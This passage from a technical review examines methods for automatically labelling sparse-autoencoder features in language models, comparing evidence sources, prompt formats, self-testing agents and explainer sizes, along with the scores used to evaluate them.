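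The experiments covered about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. Among labels written from a single source, those based on activating passages scored highest on the input test and those based on output tokens scored highest on the output test, often by wide margins that reached 15 to 30 points. Labels that combined the sources usually scored higher still, and on Gemma 2 they beat the best single source by 6% to 10% on both tests.

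The gain on the output test is expected, because the explainer had seen evidence about the output. The gain on the input test is more surprising, because when EleutherAI added promoted tokens and other information to its prompts in 2024, detection and fuzzing scores did not improve significantly and the labels often became vague. The results may differ because Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test is easier to pass. A longer label suggests more words to include in the five sentences, and a single activating token can be enough to raise a sentence's score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give this explanation for why some combinations did better than others. Their test also compares the five sentences with unrelated ones, so it hardly penalises a broad label.

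Putting the raw evidence from all the sources in one prompt generally worked better on the input test, while writing a separate label for each source and joining the labels end to end worked better on the output test. Asking a language model to merge the separate labels into one summary did worse than either method.

### Which features need it

For many features, the output tokens only repeat what the passages already show. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B:

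- In 41% of cases, the labels were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. One feature was active in passages about business and competition and promoted words about war, so its real subject was phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".
- In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label.
- In 13%, the two had no clear connection.

The sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so it probably overstates how often the two kinds agree.

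Output evidence is most useful for features whose activating passages have nothing obvious in common. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small model, that is active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern when it was given only the passages. The tokens the feature promotes were "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun, and the explainer wrote a label about female pronouns when the prompt included them. The feature seems to help the model predict a pronoun that hasn't appeared yet, so its role is hard to infer from the words it is active on.

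Such features are more common near the output. VocabProj's labels did poorly on the output test in early layers and improved in later ones. Many layers process an early feature's contribution before it affects the output, so a projection that skips those layers can mislead. On Neuronpedia, a layer-0 feature of Gemma 2 2B is labelled "explains", and its output direction suppresses the token "explains" more than any other. No list of vocabulary words can describe features that track a token's position in the text.

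Paulo and colleagues built a separate prompt for labels of this kind. The software takes ten passages that activate the feature and cuts each off at the first active token. It then boosts the feature at that point and lists the next tokens whose probability rises most. In one example, the text "Given 4x is less than 10," is followed by "4" (+0.11) and "10" (+0.04), and the correct label is "numbers". The explainer only has to recognise a group of similar words, so they could use a model with just 8 billion parameters. Their method also measures the effect in contexts where the feature is naturally active, whereas TokenChange uses random text.

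At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores for labels that describe a feature's effects had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores for ordinary labels. Some features that look uninterpretable from their passages are therefore easy to describe by their effects. Since ordinary labels describe when a feature activates and effect labels describe what it does, it seems better to store both than to combine them into one phrase. Detection can't fairly score an effect label such as "promotes gendered pronouns", because the scorer would have to guess what the subject model was about to predict.

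Output evidence can also suggest labels for features with no activating passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data and used their output tokens to construct test inputs. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. But most of these features were activated by a two-token input, made up of a start-of-text marker and one of the output tokens. Sentences written by a language model activated only 70 features, about 4% of the sample. The results show that many "dead" features can be activated, but not that they activate in ordinary text.

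VocabProj takes about 1/140 of the computation that Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate for collecting activating passages for all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B. TokenChange seems to need more computation than collecting passages at this scale, although they estimate that it needs even less than VocabProj. Collecting passages takes one run over 3.2 million tokens for all features together, while TokenChange has to process 1,024 tokens with the boost for each feature, so it would need more computation beyond a few thousand features. A large pipeline can add VocabProj's tokens to every prompt and save direct measurements for the features that remain unclear. The labelling agent in *automating interpretability with agents* works in a similar way, with promoted tokens and boosting among its tools.

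### Neuronpedia's prompts

Neuronpedia's prompts have changed in much the same way as those in the research. Its original format, *oai_token-act-pair*, uses OpenAI's list with the default instructions. In May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits* added the promoted tokens and a request to leave out padding such as "phrases related to". A month later, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a format without the one-token-per-line list.

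The new format, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, is an attempt to replicate the labelling method that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used for its diagrams of how features influence one another. It gives the explainer four kinds of evidence:

- the token with the highest activation in each passage;
- the token immediately after each of these;
- the ten tokens the feature promotes most;
- the passages themselves, cut to 24 tokens around the peak.

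The second list helps the explainer label features that predict the next word. If the following tokens share a pattern, the explainer writes "say" and then the pattern. Lin describes a feature that is active just before the number 8. With the old format, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", but the new format produced "say 8". The promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number, so the two kinds of output evidence are not interchangeable.

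For another feature, the old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label is "cities". This is easier to read, but readers can't tell from it whether the feature is active on the names of cities or predicts them. The "say" prefix would have made that clear. Some other short labels are also unclear. Neuronpedia lists a layer-20 feature as "Articles/code/data", although the token it promotes most is "asking".

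Lin supports the format with examples, not scores, and acknowledges that it may miss subtle patterns in longer texts. Neuronpedia also has *np_max-act*, a simpler version without promoted tokens, and *np_acts-logits-general*, a version for more capable explainers with fewer instructions and examples. Labels from the latter show that answers still need checking when the instructions are short. One label by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", lists words instead of naming their shared beginning, a mistake that a detection test might not have caught. In another case, the site stored many paragraphs of the explainer's working notes as the label, which a length limit would have caught.

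Neuronpedia keeps labels in the older formats alongside the new ones. In 2026, it still described a Pythia feature as "mentions of configuration settings and parameters in a document", a label from the original list format. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors on the site, including by the meaning of their labels. Two similar features can therefore have very different labels, and rank differently in a search, only because the site labelled them with different prompts.

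## Reasoning before labelling and testing the label

In the set-ups described so far, the explainer writes a label straight away. It could instead reason in writing first, or treat its first label as a draft and test it on new text.

### Reasoning in a single pass

Paulo and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. They added three stages to their usual instructions. The explainer first lists up to five of the marked words and looks for a pattern in them. Next, it notes what the passages have in common, either in the whole text or in the words around the marked ones. Finally, it forms a hypothesis and writes the label.

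A worked example demonstrates the stages on three passages containing the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample reasoning identifies the idioms, then wrongly states that activations are highest for the more common ones, in the first and third passages. The strengths of the marked tokens average 6.7, 6.8 and 6.5 in the three passages, and the second passage peaks as high as the third. The explainer is therefore imitating reasoning that finds a nonexistent pattern.

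The median scores were:

| Prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| With reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The paper's main text reports no significant gain from reasoning before labelling, while its appendix reports a slight one. The table shows a gain, of 0.01 in fuzzing, only when reasoning is compared with a prompt that leaves out the activation strengths.

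The embedding score fell by 0.03, slightly more than chance would explain. The order of the stages may be responsible, because an explainer that starts from the marked words may describe a class of words instead of a topic, and such labels tend to get lower embedding scores. The fuzzing score, which is more trustworthy, didn't change, so reasoning probably did little harm, but it made labelling much slower.

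Choi and colleagues added reasoning steps to their prompt, and simulation scores fell. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 neurons, sampling several labels for each neuron and keeping the best. They suggest that reasoning lowered the scores by making the candidate labels more alike.

Less variety among the candidate labels would lower the best score without lowering the average. The best of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation of the candidates' scores shrank from 0.15 to 0.10, the best score would fall by about 0.06. Less variety would not explain a drop in the scores of single labels.

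One possible explanation is the worked examples. Choi and colleagues wrote two for the reasoning prompt, whereas the standard prompt had one chosen at random. In their other test, extra examples lowered scores even for single labels. Using the same two examples every time could also make labels more alike, with or without reasoning. A control prompt with the same two examples and no reasoning would separate the effects of the examples from those of reasoning.

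Both tests used models from 2024 that had no special training in reasoning. Newer models are trained to reason at length before they answer, and they may choose better steps than a fixed recipe. Several of the studies below use such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none compares the same model with and without reasoning, so they don't show whether this kind of reasoning improves labels.

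### Dividing the task

Another approach is to summarise each example before looking for what the examples have in common. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) did this in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, for features of a model that processes both images and text. When they gave all of a feature's images and passages to a vision-language model at once, its descriptions were often poor. They attribute this to unreliable reasoning, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model describe the images briefly first. A 30-billion-parameter text model then read these descriptions alongside the passages, wrote one label for the images and one for the text, and judged whether the two agreed.

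A larger model performed the final step, so the staging may not fully explain the results. The method may also suit images better than text. An image has to be put into words at some point, but a passage is already in words, and a summary can lose the ones that matter. For example, a summary of "the dog won't stop barking" on its own might mention only a noisy dog. Only a comparison with other passages would show that "won't stop" was the important part.

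A different way to divide the task is by meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, tried to give each meaning of a neuron its own label:

1. GPT-4o describes the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, keeping every plausible pattern.
2. A second prompt splits these descriptions into sentences with one condition each.
3. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar sentences, and the software keeps the most central sentence of each group.
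4. GPT-4o revises each of these sentences for up to five rounds. In every round it sees the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the software keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

They applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B got about five labels each, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B got a little over two. The fourth step raised average simulation scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer.

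Some of that gain comes from selection. The software can choose among 40 new versions, eight in each of five rounds, using the same kind of score that the paper reports. In Choi and colleagues' pipeline, the best of 25 labels typically scored about 0.04 lower on fresh passages than on the ones used to select it. A correction of that size would remove most of NeuronScope's smallest gains and less than half of its largest. The comparison also covers only the revision step, so it doesn't test whether splitting the meanings helped. Nor does it test whether the revisions were better than 40 candidates written without feedback.

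The published examples raise doubts about the splitting. In one, the first descriptions of a neuron include words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final labels mentions calculation, and three are about the symbol "#" or the start of a comment in code. Another neuron has three labels: the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These look like one meaning described at three levels of breadth. An ordinary single label for the same neuron mentions American towns, often near the name of a university, which seems more useful.

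### Agents that test their own labels

NeuronScope revises labels based on a score. An agent can also revise them based on how the feature behaves on particular texts. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and decides its next step from the results. It writes a text, the software runs the subject model on that text and reports the activation, and the agent revises the label. It can therefore write close negatives for whatever label it is considering.

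In *SAGE*, GPT-5 plays all the roles in such a loop. It reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses, at least one of which describes text that should not activate the feature. It then writes a short test text for each hypothesis and checks how strongly the text activates the feature. Depending on the result, it accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. When every hypothesis is settled or the rounds run out, it reviews the evidence, can request further tests, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a label.

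Tests can correct a label that is too broad. For one feature of Qwen3 4B, the one-shot label was English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Ten passages containing "can't" would have fitted both labels, so they could not have distinguished between them.

The comparison covered ten features in each of four layers of three models, 120 in all. GPT-5 also wrote the one-shot labels, using Neuronpedia's method. Average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. A text counted as a success only if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the original passages. The simulation score rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

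The first result is less impressive than it looks, because generative accuracy measures what the agent has just practised. It also doesn't penalise labels for being too narrow, as the agent's tend to be. The simulation result is better evidence because it comes from separate passages with strong, medium and weak activations. The agent did at least as well as the one-shot labels in all 12 layers, and the average gain of 0.07 is about four standard errors if the layers are treated as independent. However, some of the labels are hard to read, such as one that begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy".

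Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a similar loop called InterpAgent. In each round, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. It computes seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, a judge's rating, and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It then revises the label to improve the weakest measures. After four rounds, the software ranks the one-shot label and its four revisions by their average position on the seven measures. These are the shares of features on which each kind of label came first:

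| Explainer | Features | One-shot label | Any revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as a consistent improvement, but each one-shot label was compared with four others. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, each would come first 20% of the time, about as often as the one-shot labels did with the two stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini, the one-shot labels came first much more often. But revisions of the same label resemble one another, so their scores may vary together. If the revisions were nearly identical, an equally good one-shot label would come first half the time, and all three results would count as improvements. The win rates don't show which reading is correct, but a direct comparison of the first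 label with the last would.

The measures are also questionable. Two revised labels for one feature both describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in nearly the same words. The texts that should have activated the feature did so 2.24 standard deviations more than the controls with the first label, but 0.72 standard deviations less than the controls with the second. The fuzzing measure marks one or two random tokens in an activating passage and counts a success if the scorer classifies them as fitting the label. Random tokens usually shouldn't fit, so the measure favours vague labels.

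### Testing both sides of a label's boundary

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, designed a score that catches narrow labels as well as broad ones. A language model writes some texts that fit the label and others that are close to it but fall outside. Let $A$ be the share of the first group that activates the feature and $B$ the share of the second that doesn't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

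$$S_{in} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

The feature in the earlier example is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop after don't" gets $A = 1$, because every text that fits it activates the feature. But if half of the nearby texts contain "won't stop", that half also activates the feature, so $B = 0.5$ and the score is 0.67, whereas ordinary generative accuracy would be 1.

The DAFI agent writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. It scores all three, identifies which has failed, repeats only the steps needed to repair it, and keeps the best version from up to ten rounds. On 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it needed about three rounds on average. The score for the input description rose from 83.3% to 93.3%, and the score for the output description from 32.5% to 69.5%.

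On 100 features, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and used about the same number of tokens. Its unrevised drafts already scored 82.1%. However, DAFI had an advantage because it worked towards this score and SAGE did not. DAFI's repairs can also include writing new test texts, so its score may rise because the test changed and not because the label improved. A fixed set of new texts, written without knowledge of either label, would make a fairer test.

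DAFI also keeps notes on repairs that worked. After it had labelled 120 features, 92% of 50 other features passed all three of its tests, up from 58%. The same notes raised the average input score on a different model, Qwen3 1.7B, from 75.3% to 80.5%. The agent may have learned from the notes to write better labels, to write easier test texts, or both.

The agent's search tools produced some of the more convincing results. One tool puts nearly every token in the subject model's vocabulary, about 256,000, into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. For one feature, no token activated it on its own, but 39 tokens, including "flawless" and "manageable", did when the agent put "Despite" in front. For another, the stored passages mostly showed the word "the", while the search found Italian "nella" and "nel" and similar forms in French, Arabic and other languages. The feature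 apparently responds to "in the" across languages, a pattern the stored passages did not show.

DAFI's descriptions add to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' evidence that what activates a feature often differs from what it promotes. Of 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, only 29% had descriptions that expressed the same concept. Most of the others had descriptions of related concepts. One feature, for example, is active on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

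### An agent that did no better

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less favourable result. They first examined one-shot labels, written with EleutherAI's delphi, for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, stay within a sentence or two, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output.

By these standards, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) were faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the wrong labels described short pieces of words, although the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the long labels used 89 words to list days and times, while the researchers used 14 to describe information about when formal events take place.

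With only 50 features, the true share could plausibly be between about 25% and 50%. The share also depends on the standard, and would be 12 of 50, or 24%, if labels didn't have to mention output effects. Kim and colleagues' experts blamed the label far less often, but they classed many features as noisy and didn't require labels to describe the output.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these faults. It could look at passages from across the activation range, find passages where the feature was inactive, see which tokens the feature promotes, boost the feature, write test texts and score its own draft labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote and scored the labels. Experienced interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia to test texts and boost features. The table gives average scores over the 27 features that had all three kinds of label.

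| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The one-shot labels and the agent's labels each came first on 13 features, and the human labels on one. The 2.2-point gap between the first two is too small to show which is better. Their scores correlate at 0.81, so if scores vary between features about as much as they did in EleutherAI's test bed, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points.

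The agent corrected some labels. For one feature, the one-shot label described a response to the preposition "on", while the agent found that the feature responds to words about television. Its labels were also usually shorter and easier to read. But it sometimes reached a correct label and then revised it into a worse one, and in long runs it lost track of its early findings. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests and then reworded the label 45 times trying to gain two points. This extra work is expensive, since labelling costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

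A much simpler program that tried several labelling strategies in turn and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both. If selection alone can raise scores this way, a study of an agent needs to compare it with the same number of untested drafts, chosen by the same scorer. The main comparisons in SAGE and DAFI lack this control.

These results don't directly contradict SAGE's, because SAGE used a stronger model and its largest gain was in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne did not measure. Still, SAGE's gain in simulation suggests that a good agent should also improve a label's predictions on ordinary passages, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent didn't.

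### Why careful labels can score badly

The human labels' low scores are harder to explain, because the experts wrote them to meet the five requirements and could test them on new text. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer has trouble applying labels with qualifications. Weak activations make up more than 98% of the total and are noisier than the strong ones, so a label that accounts for them needs exceptions and extra conditions.

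Adding conditions to a label could lower its score. Suppose the scorer recognises each condition correctly 90% of the time and rejects every inactive passage. With one condition, it accepts 90% of the activating passages, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. With four conditions that must all hold, it accepts $0.9^4$, or 66%, and the balanced accuracy falls to 0.83. If the inactive passages are random, the extra conditions do almost nothing to offset this loss.

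Qualifications can't explain every case, though. For one feature, the one-shot label was "The phrase 'so far'", with a detection score of 97.5%. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any passage that fits the first label also fits the second, so a scorer that applied both literally should have accepted at least as many activating passages with the human label. If the test had equal numbers of activating and inactive passages, the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating ones with the one-shot label. Assuming it still rejected nearly all the inactive passages with the human label, it accepted only about 18% of the activating ones.

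The wording of the labels is a likely cause of the gap. Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt introduces the label as a feature of text, "such as 'male pronouns'", and asks which passages have it. The label "The phrase 'so far'" fits that question. The human label says that the feature "activates on" the word "so" as part of a longer phrase, which describes what happens inside a model. Paraphrasing labels hardly changed detection scores in van der Ben and colleagues' study, but this doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because the scorer had written the paraphrases itself. Rewriting the human labels in the style of the one-shot labels and scoring them again would show how much of the gap is due to wording.

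The embedding scores weakly support the view that the experts had identified the right subject. The human labels were just 1.6 points behind on this measure, but it only ranks passages and could miss real errors. Another human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection. Guessing would give about 50%, so either the scorer consistently misread the label or the label was wrong, although it had held up when the researchers tested it by hand.

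Parkhamchuk and Payne also see the low human scores as weak evidence that the SAE's features limit how high scores can go. But the human labels weren't written to raise a score, so they are poor evidence of its maximum. The breakdown by feature is more relevant. The best label for each feature averaged 91.6% for features with at least half of their activation on a single token, and 76.7% for features with less than a tenth on any one token. Each group has only five features, and the difference could reflect the limits of short labels or of the scorer as much as faults in the SAE.

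The scorer's influence is clearest for features that are mainly about the output, which were about 15% of those examined. A person labelled one such feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while a one-shot label that described only the input scored 85.5%. The agent had tools for finding effects on the output but rarely used them, because doing so didn't raise its score. DAFI tests output descriptions separately, and its revisions made the largest difference on that test.

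## How large and capable the explainer needs to be

Several results so far seem to depend on how capable the explainer is. The one-token-per-line list made GPT-3.5's labels worse but not GPT-4's, and an agent built on GPT-5 improved its labels while one built on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't. But the most direct comparison in EleutherAI's test bed suggests that extra capability soon stops helping.

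### The evidence for a plateau

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written by a person, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives median scores. The human labels and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
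| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

They conclude that a larger explainer writes better labels but that the benefit tends to saturate. This seems right for fuzzing and detection, where the scores for Llama 70B, Claude and the human explainer are all within 0.01 of one another.

Scores differ more in the other two columns. Claude's embedding score is 0.03 above Llama 70B's, slightly more than chance would explain. On simulation, the human labels score 0.06 higher than Claude's. If the quartiles in the paper are correct, three quarters of the human labels scored at least 0.32, while three quarters of Claude's scored 0.32 or less. But those quartiles are suspiciously close together, given that individual labels elsewhere in the paper have simulation scores as far apart as 0.04 and 0.73. They may describe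 the uncertainty of the median instead, which would make the human lead less secure. Even so, that lead is a reason to doubt that Llama 70B's labels were as good as labels can be.

The 0.06 drop in fuzzing between the two Llama models may reflect a change of scorer as well as a change of explainer. As noted earlier, the 8B rows in the paper's comparisons of explainers and of *scorers* have identical fuzzing and detection figures, so both may come from one experiment in which the 8B model did both jobs.

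The embedding scores come from a separate encoder that stays the same whichever model does the scoring, so the drop from 0.67 to 0.64 must come from the labels unless it is due to chance. The two 8B rows have the same median simulation score but different quartiles, so the simulation scores seem to come from separate runs. The 8B model probably wrote worse labels, but how much worse they were on fuzzing and detection is unclear.

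An earlier experiment by EleutherAI, on 350 features of GPT-2, also found that better models write better labels. Open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing and scoring labels, so there was less sign of a plateau.

### Changing only the explainer

Puri and colleagues tested six explainers, using GPT-4o mini as the evaluator for all six. In the table, the clarity score uses texts written from the label, while the responsiveness and purity scores use natural passages.

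| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The largest gain by far is from 1 billion parameters to 3 billion. Part of it has little to do with understanding features, because the 1B model often failed to follow the required answer format. Above 3 billion, the gains are small but continue. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of about 0.3, two averages over 1,000 features must differ by roughly 0.03 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The gains from 8B to 70B and from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o are about that size, and all three scores rise both times. A fourth score, for the feature's effect on the output, shows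 no clear trend above 8B.

Changing the prompt improved scores about as much as using a better model. Going from no worked examples to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73. These runs apparently used GPT-4o mini, since the scores with two examples almost match its row in the table. If so, 20 examples brought it level with GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o mini, found that extra examples lowered simulation scores for neurons, so the benefit may not carry over to other set-ups. Replacing delimiters with a list of the most active words and their strengths added another 0.02 or 0.03 to each score.

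The pipeline as a whole can matter more than the choice of explainer. Neuronpedia's labels for the same SAE had a clarity of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for Puri and colleagues' labels. That gap is larger than the one between a 3B model and GPT-4o. It probably overstates their pipeline's advantage, because they had tuned their prompts on this layer using these scores. Even so, a difference between two sets of labels may not be due to the explainer if the prompts could also have differed.

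Two small explainers of similar ability seem to be interchangeable on average. When van der Ben and colleagues switched from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini, none of their four average scores on Pythia changed by more than 0.013. Across both subject models, the choice of explainer accounted for 5% to 11% of the variation in scores, compared with 23% to 60% for the choice of corpus. The researchers deliberately chose explainers of similar capability, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of size.

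Some current work avoids having a model score its own labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write labels and score the other's. This removes any advantage from a model's familiarity with its own phrasing, but it doesn't separate the explainer's ability from the scorer's. If Qwen's labels scored higher, the reason could be that Qwen writes better labels or that Mistral is better at scoring. Both models would have to score both sets of labels to tell which.

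### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

The newest explainers in these comparisons are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. *SAEExplainer* compares their labels with Neuronpedia's default labels, which it attributes to GPT-4o mini. The comparison covers 300 features in each of six layers. GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten texts to fit each label, and a text counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the highest activation in Neuronpedia's records. The table gives generative accuracy in percent.

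| Subject model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

In the first four layers, the newer models gained about 20 points on average. No feature can gain more than 100, so at least a fifth of the features got a higher-scoring label. This makes a plateau at the level of a 2024 model unlikely.

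Most of the gain disappears on Gemma 2 27B. GPT-5 scored 2.4 points below the small model in layer 10, but this could easily be chance, since the margin of error on such differences is about four points either way in the paper's resampling tests. GPT-5's labels in Llama's layer 15 also scored two points lower in one of those tests than in the main results. Claude's gain of 6.7 points in layer 10 is probably real.

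The prompts may have differed too. All the labels came from Neuronpedia, and *SAEExplainer* names the models that wrote them but not the prompts. Neuronpedia introduced its newer prompt format in June 2025, before either of the newer models came out, so their labels may have been written with that format and the default labels without it. Given how much the pipeline mattered in the comparison above, some of the 20 points could be due to the prompt.

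The default labels for Gemma 2 27B may also have come from a different prompt than those for the two smaller models. The paper's explainer, which learned to write labels from the defaults for each subject model, produces phrases like "terms related to inflation" for the smaller models, but for the 27B model it writes sentences that begin "The neuron fires on" and often list example words, such as "wifi", "ssid" and "WPA". If the default labels for that model also list examples, GPT-5.4 mini could copy them into its texts, which would raise the small explainer's score. The newer models' lead may have shrunk in layer 10 because the baseline was better, but that can't be the explanation for layer 22, where all three explainers scored below 20%.

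Two other tests on the same features are consistent with the main result. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, labels from both newer models beat the default labels in all six layers, by 4 to 21 points. In the output test, they gained only about three points on average. This pattern would be expected if the newer models' extra ability helped them read the passages, which contain little evidence about the output.

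The third piece of evidence comes from human scorers rather than a language model. Three annotators saw a label and two passages with similar meanings, and had to pick the passage that strongly activated the feature over the one that didn't activate it at all. Out of 50 features, they were right on an average of 31 with the default labels, 37 with GPT's and 41 with Claude's. Guessing would give 25. With so few features, only Claude's lead over the default labels is reasonably secure, but that lead is large, with the margin over guessing rising from 6 to nearly 16.

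### Why some scores level off

Detection and generative accuracy can give such different results because vague labels lower generative accuracy much more than detection scores. In the earlier "stop" example, the broad label scored 0.999 on detection with random negatives, against 1 for the correct label. But only one "stop" in ten activated the feature, so typical texts written from the broad label would have a generative accuracy of about 10%, compared with nearly 100% for the correct one. A better explainer that replaced the broad label with the correct one would gain 0.001 on detection and about 90 percentage points on generative accuracy.

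This probably explains much of the apparent plateau. EleutherAI saw a sign of it in 2024, when text generated from a significant fraction of 300 labels for a GPT-2 SAE did not activate the labelled feature. The clarity scores from Puri and colleagues also rely on generated text but rose much less than generative accuracy. One reason may be that clarity only compares activations on the generated text with those on natural text. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all natural text, so even a faint activation counts in full, whereas generative accuracy in *SAEExplainer* required an activation of half the maximum.

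A weak scorer can also hide an improvement. If a scorer gets a share $e$ of its judgements wrong at random, it compresses every score towards 0.5:

$$BA_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(BA_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $e = 0.15$, two labels with true scores of 0.90 and 0.95 would get 0.78 and 0.815. With $e = 0.25$, the gap would shrink to 0.025, which is about the smallest difference in detection score that 500 features can reliably show. Errors of this size are plausible. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of the passages that GPT-4o considered clear matches for a label, but on only 45% of the partial matches, which are where a more precise label should help.

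The prompts may have limited the stronger models' labels. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's labels might have been better with a prompt optimised for Claude. Their prompt also asks for a short description and discourages examples, so an explainer that detected more detail had little room to include it.

The features must limit how well any explainer can do, because no explainer can find a pattern that isn't there. Kim and colleagues' experts classed nearly half of the features in one SAE as noisy. If that is typical, changing the explainer may make little difference for half the features in a test. But the prompted models haven't reached this limit. On Gemma 2 27B, the trained explainer in *SAEExplainer* scored 53.6% in layer 10 and 26.6% in layer 22, well above both GPT-5 and Claude. Training on a similar measure gave it an advantage, but the texts it was scored on did activate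 the features.

### What a small explainer loses

Small explainers usually find the right subject. The 3B model in the comparison by Puri and colleagues had a responsiveness of 0.73 against GPT-4o's 0.80, a difference of only about 0.035 in AUROC. Small explainers tend to miss the detail that separates a feature from others with the same subject.

For example, Neuronpedia's default labels for two features of Llama 3.1 8B are "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements, especially for styling and layout, and the second as code that fills and migrates databases, especially in the Laravel framework. Either feature would be hard to find from its default label.

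*SAEExplainer* measured how often features with very different directions get similar labels, using 2,000 features from one layer. It took the 10% of feature pairs whose decoder directions were least alike and counted how many had labels among the 10% most alike. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. It was 6.7% for Claude's labels and 15.9% for the default labels, so with the default labels, features with very different directions were more likely than average to get similar labels. The small model seems to reuse the same stock phrases when it can't identify a feature precisely.

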